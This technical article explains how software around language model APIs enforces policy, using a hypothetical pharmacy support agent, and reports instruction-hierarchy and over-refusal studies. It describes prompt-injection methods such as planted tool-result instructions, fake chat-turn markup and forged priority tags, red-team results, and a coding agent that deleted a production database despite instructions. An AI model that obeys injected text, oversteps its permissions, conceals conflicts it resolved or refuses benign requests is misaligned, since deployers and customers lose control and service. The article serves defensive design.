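# Interface features of language model APIs that enable external policy enforcement

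## What it means to enforce a policy from outside the model

A language model API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send text to a language model on another company's computers and receive the model's output. The company that builds on the model usually does not hold its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so it cannot retrain the model to follow a rule or look inside it to see whether it will. External policy enforcement means imposing rules with software around the model, which reads the inputs and outputs and can stop an action before it takes effect. How much this software can do depends on which parts of the exchange the API delivers as separate, labelled fields and which it delivers only as prose.

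In *From Alignment to Access Control*, a survey from IBM Research, Baracaldo (2026) found that people in this field use "policy" to mean privacy statutes, bans on discussing competitors, airline rebooking rules and database permissions. Her working definition is a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. This excludes statutes, because somebody has to break a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation into specific rules before software can act on it. Software can only try to enforce vaguer requirements, such as a ban on flattery.

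The example here is a hypothetical online pharmacy. Its customer-support agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds, and it must follow three rules. Refunds over $100 need a staff member's approval. The agent may share order records only with the customer who placed the order. It may not give individual dosing advice.

### What passes between an application and a model

The provider is the company that serves the model through an API. The deployer is the company that builds an application on the model and sets its rules, in this case the pharmacy. When a customer writes to the agent, the pharmacy's software sends the provider a request. The request names a model and includes the conversation so far, usually with a system-level instruction, which is text in a separate role that the model is trained to prioritize over the user's messages. The request can also include a list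 of tools. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a tool definition includes a name, a description of when to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The pharmacy might define `get_order`, which takes an order number, and `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, so the model receives them as text, in a format it was trained on.

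The response is a small record. The sample in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* has an identifier, a list of content blocks, a count of the tokens (word fragments) read and written, and a stop reason. The stop reason is a code from a fixed list that indicates why generation ended, such as that the answer was complete, the text hit a length limit, the model is calling a tool, or the model declined. Software can branch on that code without reading the generated text.

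When the model calls a tool, the response contains a structured tool call, which gives the tool's name and its arguments in a field of their own. Nothing has happened to any order at this point. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The work falls to the harness, the program that calls the model in a loop, runs the tools and returns the results. For a customer who wants $140 back, the loop runs like this:

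1. The harness sends the customer's message and the tool definitions to the provider.
2. The response comes back with the stop reason `tool_use` and a call to `get_order`.
3. The harness looks the order up in the pharmacy's database.
4. The harness sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's response and the order record.
5. The next response calls `issue_refund` for $140. The harness deals with that call in the same way, and the loop continues until a response arrives with some other stop reason, usually a finished answer to the customer.

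The pharmacy's own code holds the call before it is executed. This creates an enforcement point, a place where software can stop an action or output before it takes effect. Some tools don't provide one. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, so the deployer normally sees the call and its result together, after the tool has run. With these tools, a single request can include up to ten rounds by default.

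The harness can also intervene in the request that carries the results back. Since it assembles the conversation, it can remove a line from an order record before the model reads it. OpenAI's samples also show a variant in which the application sends only the previous response's identifier and the new material. Software that inspects only one such request does not see the whole conversation.

### Who can see and change what

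The provider trains the model, holds its weights, runs its own safety filters and decides which fields the API exposes. It receives everything the application sends, including tool results, but it does not see the pharmacy's database or what the pharmacy's code did with a tool call unless the harness sends that information.

The deployer is in nearly the opposite position. It writes the system-level instructions, chooses the tools, runs most of them and knows which customer has logged in, but it cannot change the model itself. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability, divides this role between integrators, who build the prompts and tools, and deployers, who set policy and run the system. In a small firm, the same people do both.

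A gateway is software between an application and a model, or between an agent and its tools, that can read, change or block the messages passing through it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one that connects a large organisation to several model vendors. An administrator registers a model, can first open it to a named list of people with a spending limit and an expiry date, and later releases it to everyone. The gateway operator therefore decides who can use each model and how much they can spend, and can also inspect content. But the operator sees only the messages that pass through, so if the gateway is between the application and the model, the operator can see a call requesting a refund but not whether the money moved.

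Tool servers, the programs that carry out the calls, have less information about the conversation but more about the resources the calls affect. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the design document of a standard for connecting agents to tools, keeps the full conversation with the host application and gives each server only the context it needs. A refund server would receive an order number and an amount without the customer's explanation, but it controls the payment system and can refuse the refund. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) uses that position by placing a checkpoint between the agent's tool client and the data. The data's owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and the builder of a particular agent can narrow them but not widen them.

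Users control what they type and see what the application displays. Outsiders can also get text into the conversation. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, assumes that an attacker can plant instructions in documents, messages or tool results and so influence which calls the agent proposes. Any check that relies on the model's output to establish who is asking, or why, is vulnerable to the same attack.

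### The reference monitor

The reference monitor is an old standard for such checkpoints in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents it as the kind of protection a panel working for the US Air Force recommended for shared computers, where people with different clearances could run programs and any user might be hostile. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

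The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Without the third property, nobody can know that the first two hold. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the check would have failed the third requirement, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

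A rule that exists only in a prompt meets this standard poorly, because users' messages and tool results enter the same input and can change the rule's effect, and because nobody can test a large language model completely. A check in the harness or at a tool server can meet it much better. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where the agent's host machine exchanges data with the outside, so every event in either direction passes through the monitor. In *Agenra*, the agent can submit tool calls but cannot change the policy or issue approvals, and the core that checks the calls has machine-checked proofs.

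The idea has two limits. A monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy, as *Agenra* acknowledges. Anderson also left user authentication outside the concept, so the monitor depends on something else to establish who each user is. The pharmacy's record rule relies on the customer login for this, and even a perfect check won't protect customers if that login is weak.

### Deciding and blocking

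In conventional access control, as Baracaldo describes it, a policy enforcement point intercepts an action and passes it to a policy decision point, which checks the stored rules and returns "grant" or "deny". The enforcement point then allows or blocks the action. Because the rules are stored separately, a pharmacy could lower its refund limit from $100 to $80 without changing the application's code.

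Several agent systems copy this split between deciding and enforcing. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a monitor sends a description of the proposed action to a separate policy engine, then releases or withholds the action based on the engine's decision. *AgentGuard* (2026) adds another verdict, "review", which applies to a refund over $100.

If nothing acts on a verdict, it is only a log entry. Logging verdicts can still be useful. Operators of the gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, for example, run new controls in a shadow mode before letting them block. But an alert that arrives after the refund has gone out does not enforce the policy.

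The timing of the decision also matters. *Kairos* points out that a monitor limited to "release" and "refuse" must decide as soon as an action is proposed, using only what has happened so far, so it will either refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks. The paper proposes holding the action's effects in a staging area and deciding just before they become irreversible. A pharmacy can do this with a refund by keeping it in a queue, but not with a sentence the customer has already read.

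### Strict and fuzzy rules, hard and soft enforcement

Baracaldo sorts enforcement schemes along three dimensions. The first is how precisely the policy is defined, from strict (a list of forbidden words) to fuzzy ("prevent hateful speech"). The second is the strength of the mechanism. Hard enforcement uses deterministic code whose result does not depend on whether the model complies, while soft enforcement relies on a model's behaviour or judgement and so succeeds only with some probability. The third is where in the stack enforcement happens, which can be inside the model, in the harness, or at a tool server.

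In her scheme, strict rules suit hard enforcement, and fuzzy rules suit soft enforcement because nothing better exists for them. She criticizes deployers for only writing a strict rule into a prompt when code could enforce it, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Database permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. She accepts putting the rule in the prompt as guidance, but not counting it as enforcement.

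One incident shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Baracaldo also cites experiments. In one, agents encountered simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file, and 64.7% of those runs led to dangerous actions, including attempts to get around access controls. In another, an attack called FragFuse defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, and then three separate guards that relied on language models. Moving a check out of the main model therefore does not make it a hard constraint if another language model does the checking.

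*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reaches a similar view from engineering practice. When agents with different roles share the same tools, a prompt-based rule works only if the software assembles the right prompt for every request. The paper argues that tool access should instead work like database access, where the database itself restricts which rows an application can read. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates declarative rules on tool calls as deployable today against a hostile user when the deployer cooperates, but as weaker against someone who can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). It adds that checks outside the model may hold up better in that case.

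Hard enforcement can still be incorrect. Baracaldo lists removing social security numbers and names as a job for pattern matching. This works well for social security numbers because they have a fixed format, but names don't, and a deterministic filter that misses an unusual name will miss it every time.

### The pharmacy's three rules

The refund rule is strict. The amount is a named argument in the tool call, so the harness or the payment service can compare it with 100 and hold anything larger. The approval has to come from the pharmacy's staff system, because the model could fill in an `approved` argument itself. Comparing the amount is easy only because the call is structured. If the agent typed commands into a terminal instead, there would be no amount field to check. *Tether* (2026) notes that existing monitors for agents assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets.

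The record rule is strict as well. Code can check that the logged-in customer placed the order, and the natural place for this check is the order server, next to the data. The customer's identity should come from the login session, never from the model's arguments. For reliability, OpenAI likewise advises that code supply the order number when the application already knows it, instead of having the tool ask the model for it.

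A rule against dosing advice is hard to enforce this way because no field in the response marks a sentence as advice for an individual. "The label says one tablet twice a day" may be acceptable, while "at your weight you could take two" is not, and a filter that blocked every mention of milligrams would also stop the agent from reading an order back to the customer. Code can enforce part of the rule by giving the agent no dosage calculator. The rest needs judgement, either from the model under a system-level instruction or from a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as allowed or not. The pharmacy can write deterministic code that withholds every answer until the guard model has passed it, but enforcement of the rule as a whole is still soft because the guard model's verdict is not deterministic.

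What an outsider can decide thus varies with what the interface provides. Some of the features below appear only in some APIs.

| Interface feature | Where it appears | Decision it lets an outsider make |
|---|---|---|
| System-level instruction | Request | Which rules to state to the model with priority over the user's text |
| Tool list | Request | Which actions to offer the model |
| User identifier | Request | Whose activity to limit or investigate |
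| Structured tool call | Response | Whether to run, change, hold or refuse a particular action |
| Marked refusal (a refusal in its own field) | Response | Whether to log it, retry elsewhere or bring in a person, without interpreting prose |
| Token probabilities | Response | Whether a model's verdict is certain enough to act on |
| Reasoning text | Response | Whether to flag a case for closer review |

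## System-level instructions as a way to state policy

The pharmacy has to state its dosing rule to the model in words, usually in the system-level instruction. The request keeps this instruction separate from the customer's text, but the two are combined into one sequence before the model processes them. How reliably the model prioritizes the pharmacy's text therefore depends on its training.

### How roles become tokens

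A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so the serving software converts the list of messages into one before each call. It uses a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks where each message starts and whom it comes from. OpenAI documents the pattern for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run). Each message consists of a special token that opens it, the name of the role, a second special token that ends this header, the text, and a third special token that closes the message.

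The pharmacy's request would become a system message, a developer message with the pharmacy's rules and tool definitions, the customer's message, and an open assistant header, after which the model writes its reply. An order record that `get_order` returns becomes one more message, with the tool's name as its role. In this format, the system message holds settings such as the date and reasoning effort, while the developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) points out that other model families express the same roles with entirely different special tokens. Each family's template was set during its training.

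A role marker is therefore one more token in the input. An operating system can stop a user's program from accessing protected memory, but nothing comparable stops the customer's tokens from influencing the answer as much as the pharmacy's do. The marker influences the model only because training rewarded responses that respected it.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how 14 open-weight models weigh conflicting instructions. They gave each model instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as different naming styles for the same field. They kept the wording fixed and varied the position, the role and a text label such as "Operator policy for this deployment", then used code to score almost 1.9 million replies. In the Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, a policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines, at every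 model size and with reasoning on or off. On gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to rank the developer's text over the user's, the policy won most of the conflicts in which the model acted.

The study also tested sending the same policy first, as a labeled user message. In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, this worked better than the real system or developer role in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The study doesn't cover the closed models that most API customers use, but a company that hosts an open-weight model can't assume that the system role adds any authority.

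Whoever runs the model can make it follow the system message more often. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested older Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which followed the system message's constraint in only 4% to 18% of conflicts. Adding a sentence to stress the constraint raised the rate to 32% at best. Editing the values that the model caches while it reads the prompt, so that the system text has more influence and the user's text has less, raised it to as much as 92%. According to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which side will win a conflict can also be predicted from the internal activations of three models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.97. An API deployer normally can't access the cached values or the activations, and can only choose the model and the wording and position of the text.

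### Who can write to the system role

The application sets each message's role, and the model never generates it, according to an early version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI adds the messages at the top level, the developer writes those at the next level, and end users' input arrives as user messages. A customer who types into the pharmacy's chat box therefore cannot select a higher role.

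That protection ends if the application copies the customer's text into a higher role. For example, a template that inserts the customer's display name into the system prompt lets the customer write text there. Customers can also type text that looks like a role marker. The real markers have reserved token numbers, so a careful renderer encodes the imitation as ordinary text, but it can still influence the model. Laddha and colleagues cite the ChatInject attack, which succeeded more often when it formatted text in a tool's output to look like chat turns.

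A gateway between the application and the provider can add system text too. A company with many applications could use it to add the dosing rule to every request without relying on each team to remember it. The provider can't tell the gateway's lines from the application's, since both arrive in the same field, so the gateway's rule has no higher rank than the text around it. Order may then matter. Laddha and colleagues found that when two conflicting lines shared the system or developer message, the models they tested followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. On those models, a gateway should put its text first and, better still, remove any line that contradicts it.

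### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024 as a rule for such conflicts, along with a way to train models to follow it. In their version, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool results. OpenAI later added the developer role, so the order became system, developer, user, tool.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then

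Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the pharmacy's developer message rules out individual dosing advice. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can comply without breaking this rule, so it should answer in Spanish. If a customer asks how many tablets to take at their weight, the model cannot comply without breaking the rule, so it should ignore the request.

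The formula can let tool results direct the model. If a product page contains an instruction to recommend a particular brand, and neither the pharmacy's rules nor the customer's request excludes this, the intersection is not empty and the formula has the model comply. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which tool results supply information but have no authority to give instructions unless a higher role grants it. The stricter rule suits the pharmacy better, but the pharmacy has to write it into the system prompt if the model was trained to follow the looser one.

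Conflicts between instructions of equal rank also need a convention. Guo and colleagues prompted a monitoring model to treat the later instruction as superseding the earlier one. Laddha and colleagues measured the opposite within a single message, where the earlier instruction took precedence.

### Training on IH-Challenge

IH-Challenge is OpenAI's public dataset for teaching models the instruction hierarchy by reinforcement learning. In this method, a grader scores a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The dataset is designed to address three problems. A model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated rather than because it misjudged their rank. A language model acting as grader makes mistakes that the model in training can exploit. A model can also score well on conflicts by refusing everything.

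The team first had a language model write task skeletons. Each has an instruction from a higher role, an empty slot for a message from a lower role, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instructions are deliberately easy, such as to include the word "kiwi" or produce valid JSON (a structured text format). The grader checks only the higher instruction, so it still works whatever message later fills the slot. The team tested each grader on responses that should pass and ones that should fail, then reviewed the tasks by hand.

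During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the grader passed the response, and revises the message within a fixed budget. The model in training then answers the final message several times and is updated using the grader's scores. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

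One group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. Without that group, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The results for GPT-5-Mini before and after this training were as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
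| Developer's instruction kept against the user's | 83% | 95% |
| System instruction kept against the developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Injected instructions resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Injected instructions resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
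| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The second row matters most for the pharmacy, because its rules are developer text and its customers write user messages. The human attackers give a better idea of what a persistent customer could do. They were 127 paid remote workers who earned a bounty for each success and revised their attacks as they went. They made about 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, which is low for one message, but the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. An attacker model also succeeded more and more often as it trained against a frozen copy of the trained model.

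Repeating the higher instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For the trained model, such additions to the prompt or the pipeline improved robustness little and reduced capability more. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the trained version as an internal model, so customers who call GPT-5-Mini can't assume they will get the results in the right-hand column.

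The range of conflicts in the training data also matters. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) covers conflicts between whole tasks. For example, the system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside XML tags when that message is itself a request to process some text. The correct response wraps the request without carrying it out. A pharmacy that uses a model to translate or sort customers' emails would depend on this ability. Training two models on such pairs complemented the conflict types in existing datasets.

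### How often models keep to the system prompt

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflict scenarios, five times each. In some scenarios the user challenges a rule in the system message, and in others a tool result contains an instruction that the user never gave. A program checks each response and tool call, with help from a language model where the criterion depends on meaning. The controls are 365 scenarios without a conflict.

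On average, the models followed the system message's rule in 84.6% of conflicts with the user and did not follow the tool result's instruction in 69.6% of cases. They passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the respective controls, so the conflict accounts for most of the failures. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. GPT 5.4 followed the system message in 98.3% of conflicts, and Claude Opus 4.6 never followed an instruction in a tool result, though both models now have successors.

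The averages also differ by type of rule, and several types resemble the pharmacy's.

| Rule in the system message | Average compliance | Closest case at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Which topics and opinions are allowed | 93.8% | No individual dosing advice |
| Which arguments a tool call may contain | 91.5% | No refund over $100 without approval |
| What information the model may disclose | 82.0% | Order records only for the customer who ordered |
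| Which tools the model may call | 71.0% | A ban on using the refund tool at all |

The last average is low mainly because of blanket bans. Models obeyed a ban on all tools in 53.2% of conflicts, and a ban on one named tool in 89.5%. The score for topics probably overstates how well models would follow the dosing rule. The pharmacy needs a model to discuss a medicine while withholding one kind of statement about it, which is harder than staying off a subject.

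McCauley and colleagues also varied the strictness of the wording. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance against users from 78.3% to 93.2%. A still stricter version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored 85.0%. To count as compliant under that version, a response had to both follow the rule and use the prescribed refusal, so the drop doesn't show that more models broke the rule itself.

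Warnings about tool results helped some models far more than others. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but a detailed warning raised Grok to 88.9% and Nova only to 35.2%. A deployer therefore has to test a stronger prompt on the model it uses, and repeat the test when it changes models. The scenarios also have only one user message each, so they provide little evidence about how an agent responds when a customer keeps pressuring it over a long conversation.

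### More sources than roles

Four roles may be too few for an agent. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group chat in which administrators, moderators and ordinary members all write as "user". A coding agent likewise gets guidelines from system prompts, skill files and tool descriptions, which deserve different levels of trust. At the pharmacy, a note from a pharmacist, a courier's tracking message and a supplier's product page would all come back as tool results, so no role label would rank the pharmacist's note above the supplier's page.

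One proposal is to tag each instruction with a priority number and tell the model how to compare the numbers. The harness assigns the numbers based on information about each source, and end users never assign them. The accompanying benchmark has 853 tasks, split between coding and general agent work, with up to 12 priority levels in one task. The tasks contain openly contradictory instructions, with no attempt to trick the model.

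The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. On the coding tasks, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12. Writing the same priorities in a different number format lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points each. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high reasoning setting.

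These scores are lower than they would be for a single rule, because a model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction. Each coding task has six, so a model that followed each instruction 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 43% of these tasks. This all-or-nothing scoring is still relevant to a deployer with twelve rules in its prompt, since one broken rule can be enough to cause harm.

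Priority tags also need protection because they are ordinary text inside a message, so anyone who can get text into the conversation could write a tag with a high priority. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it. For the pharmacy, it is safer to handle as much as possible in the harness, for example by dropping instructions from supplier pages before the model sees them.

The model should sometimes treat a tool result as authoritative. McCauley and colleagues mention a system that instructs the model to follow an authenticated permission checker's decision. The pharmacy's staff approval works the same way, and the system prompt can instruct the model to respect it. The payment service still has to verify the approval, because the model can't distinguish a genuine approval from a document falsely presented as one.

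### Refusing more without distinguishing better

When a stricter system prompt leads to more refusals of dosing questions, the pharmacy may think that the model has become better at recognising them. It may instead be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these possibilities with two numbers. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of benign requests that it refuses. Then

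d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p below it. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from benign requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

Suppose a new system prompt raises H from 80% to 95% and F from 5% to 20%. Before the change, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.49 and c is 0.40. Afterwards, z(H) is 1.64 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is still about 2.49 but c is −0.40. If F had stayed at 5% while H rose to 95%, d′ would have risen to 3.29.

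If 20 of 1,000 messages ask for individual dosing advice, the model would refuse 19 of them under the stricter prompt instead of 16. It would also refuse 196 of the other 980 messages instead of 49.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether system prompts change response bias, discriminability or both. They wrote prompts for eight priorities, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe help, each at three levels of clarity. These levels ranged from a vague aim to explicit conditions with a default for doubtful cases. They then gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt.

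Once the other factors are taken out, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in d′, and the prompt's priority for 8%. For c, the prompt's priority accounted for 29%. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts about refusing than under prompts about answering, with average c values of 0.30 and 0.55 respectively. At those values, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, would refuse about 82% of harmful requests and 7% of benign ones under prompts about refusing, and about 74% and 4% under prompts about answering. The shift in the worked example is roughly three times as large.

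Clearer prompts had the same kind of effect. The average c (response bias) fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for explicit ones with a default, while d′ (sensitivity) stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. More precise wording therefore had little effect on how well a model could tell cases apart.

The study has limitations. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30. A small language model classified the responses without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels in only 69% of 105 cases from the frontier models. The prompts stated general safety priorities, so the study doesn't test system prompts that tell the model something it could not otherwise know, such as which products the pharmacy's licence covers. Those prompts might well raise d′.

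### What belongs in the pharmacy's system prompt

The dosing rule belongs in the system prompt because the model can use the whole context when it writes the answer. A guard model that checks the finished text has its own sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), so it would make the same two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, and it would run too late to shape the answer. In the system prompt, the operator can tell the model to explain what the label says and refer the customer to a pharmacist, whereas a filter can only withhold the message.

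Such requests have some effect. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, asking for safe help in the prompt raised the share of responses offering it from 2.8% to 6.8%, and asking for clarification raised the rate of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. Adding a monitor is still worthwhile. In the tests with human attackers, adding one to the trained GPT-5-Mini reduced the share of tasks they broke from 11.7% to 7.1%.

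The pharmacy should first choose a model by its d′ on real questions that pharmacists have sorted into acceptable and unacceptable, because wording is unlikely to make up for a model that can't tell the two apart. The pharmacy can then adjust the wording until the balance between missed advice and needless refusals is acceptable.

The refund limit and the record rule should also appear in the prompt, but only to guide the agent's behavior. With the limit in its prompt, the agent can tell a customer that a $140 refund needs approval instead of promising the money. Average compliance of 91.5% for rules on tool arguments is good enough for that purpose but far too low for controlling payments. The prompt should take the limit from the same stored setting as the code. Otherwise, if the limit drops to $80, the agent will keep promising $90 refunds that the payment service then holds.

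The pharmacy also can't count on the agent to report when it has followed a conflicting instruction instead of the system prompt. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. To find out how often customers get dosing advice anyway, the pharmacy has to read a sample of the conversations.

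## How a tool call becomes a record that software can check

To enforce the refund limit, the payment service needs the amount as a number in a known place. A language model only produces tokens, so the provider's software must find the tool call among them and convert it into a record. The reliability of that record depends partly on the tool definition the pharmacy writes and a few settings in its request.

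### The tool definition

In Anthropic's format, the definition of the refund tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one order, in US dollars.",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
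    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool. The schema, under `input_schema`, lists two arguments with their types, requires both and allows no others. When `strict` is true, the provider enforces the schema while the model generates the call.

Anthropic's API, like OpenAI's, puts the tool's definition into the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the prompt contains, in order, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the deployer's own system prompt and the tool settings. The added instructions take up 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. The tool's description is in the same prompt as the pharmacy's rules, so the two should agree. A description such as "Use this whenever a customer is unhappy" would work against the refund limit.

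### From tokens to a separate field

The model writes the call as text, in a format it learned during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, write a header that names the function, a marker that announces JSON, the arguments, and a marker that ends the call, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026). Anthropic finds calls in its models' output with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The serving software then moves the call into a field of its own, with an identifier. For the $140 refund, Anthropic's API would return this block:

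```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01A",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {"order_id": "58213", "amount": 140}
}
```

OpenAI's Responses API would return the same call as an item in a list of outputs:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7Q",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\":\"58213\",\"amount\":140}"
}
```

OpenAI's `arguments` field is a string that contains JSON, so the harness has to parse it before reading the amount. Searching the raw string for a forbidden value is unreliable. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* warns that its models escape some characters, such as the forward slash, differently between versions.

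In Anthropic's API, the stop reason `tool_use` signals that a call is waiting. OpenAI's sample code loops through the list of outputs and selects every item of type `function_call`.

The same response can contain ordinary text before the call, because Claude models often comment on what they are about to do. At the pharmacy, that text might be "I'm sending your $140 back now". If the application displays it immediately, the customer reads a promise before the harness has checked the call. The harness should therefore also hold the text until it has allowed or blocked the refund.

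Sometimes the parser misses a call, and the call's markup ends up in the visible text. Ronacher read the compressed code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the agent checks for such leaks and has the model try again. A missed call causes a delay but doesn't trigger an action, such as issuing a refund, unless the harness is designed to run calls it finds in ordinary text.

### The result that goes back to the model

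A $140 refund needs approval, so the harness puts it in a queue and doesn't run it. It still has to answer the call, because Anthropic's API rejects the next request if any call lacks a result. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* recommends an error flag and a brief explanation for a call that the harness chose not to run:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01A",
  "is_error": true,
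  "content": "Not executed: this refund is waiting for staff approval."
}
```

The explanation should state a fact rather than give an instruction, because Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as possibly coming from an untrusted third party. Claude might treat a result that read "Tell the customer to wait and do not try again" as a possible prompt injection. The pharmacy can put that instruction in the system prompt instead.

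The two interfaces carry much the same information under different names.

| | OpenAI (Responses API) | Anthropic (Messages API) |
|---|---|---|
| Schema in the definition | `parameters` | `input_schema` |
| Call | `function_call` item | `tool_use` block |
| Identifier | `call_id` | `id` |
| Arguments | `arguments`, a string of JSON | `input`, an object |
| Sign that a call is waiting | A `function_call` item in the output | Stop reason `tool_use` |
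| Result | `function_call_output` with the same `call_id` | `tool_result` with the same identifier in `tool_use_id` |
| Report of a blocked call | Text or an error code in the output | `is_error` and a text |
| Setting for one call at a time | `parallel_tool_calls: false` | `disable_parallel_tool_use: true` inside `tool_choice` |

A gateway in front of both providers can convert each record into a common form containing a tool name, parsed arguments and an identifier, then apply the same rules to every record.

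### Constrained decoding

Without further measures, the schema is only text in the model's context, and the model may not follow it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers but may receive the text "two" or "2" instead. A check that compares this text with the number 100 could fail or give a meaningless answer.

Constrained decoding prevents such errors during generation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company restricts that choice. Its software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. After each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the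 rest.

Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, given the text so far, and let V be the set of tokens that the grammar allows next. The new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in V, if t is in V, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has just written `"amount":` and only three tokens have any probability. The order cost $120 plus $20 for delivery.

| Next token | What it would mean | Before | After |
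|---|---|---|---|
| `140` | The full amount | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| `"` | The start of a string, which the schema excludes | 0.30 | 0 |
| `120` | The price without delivery | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The probabilities of the two allowed tokens add up to 0.70, so the software divides each by 0.70. The type error is now impossible, but the probability of the wrong amount has risen from 20% to 29%. Constrained decoding doesn't change the ratio between the two probabilities, because both tokens are valid numbers.

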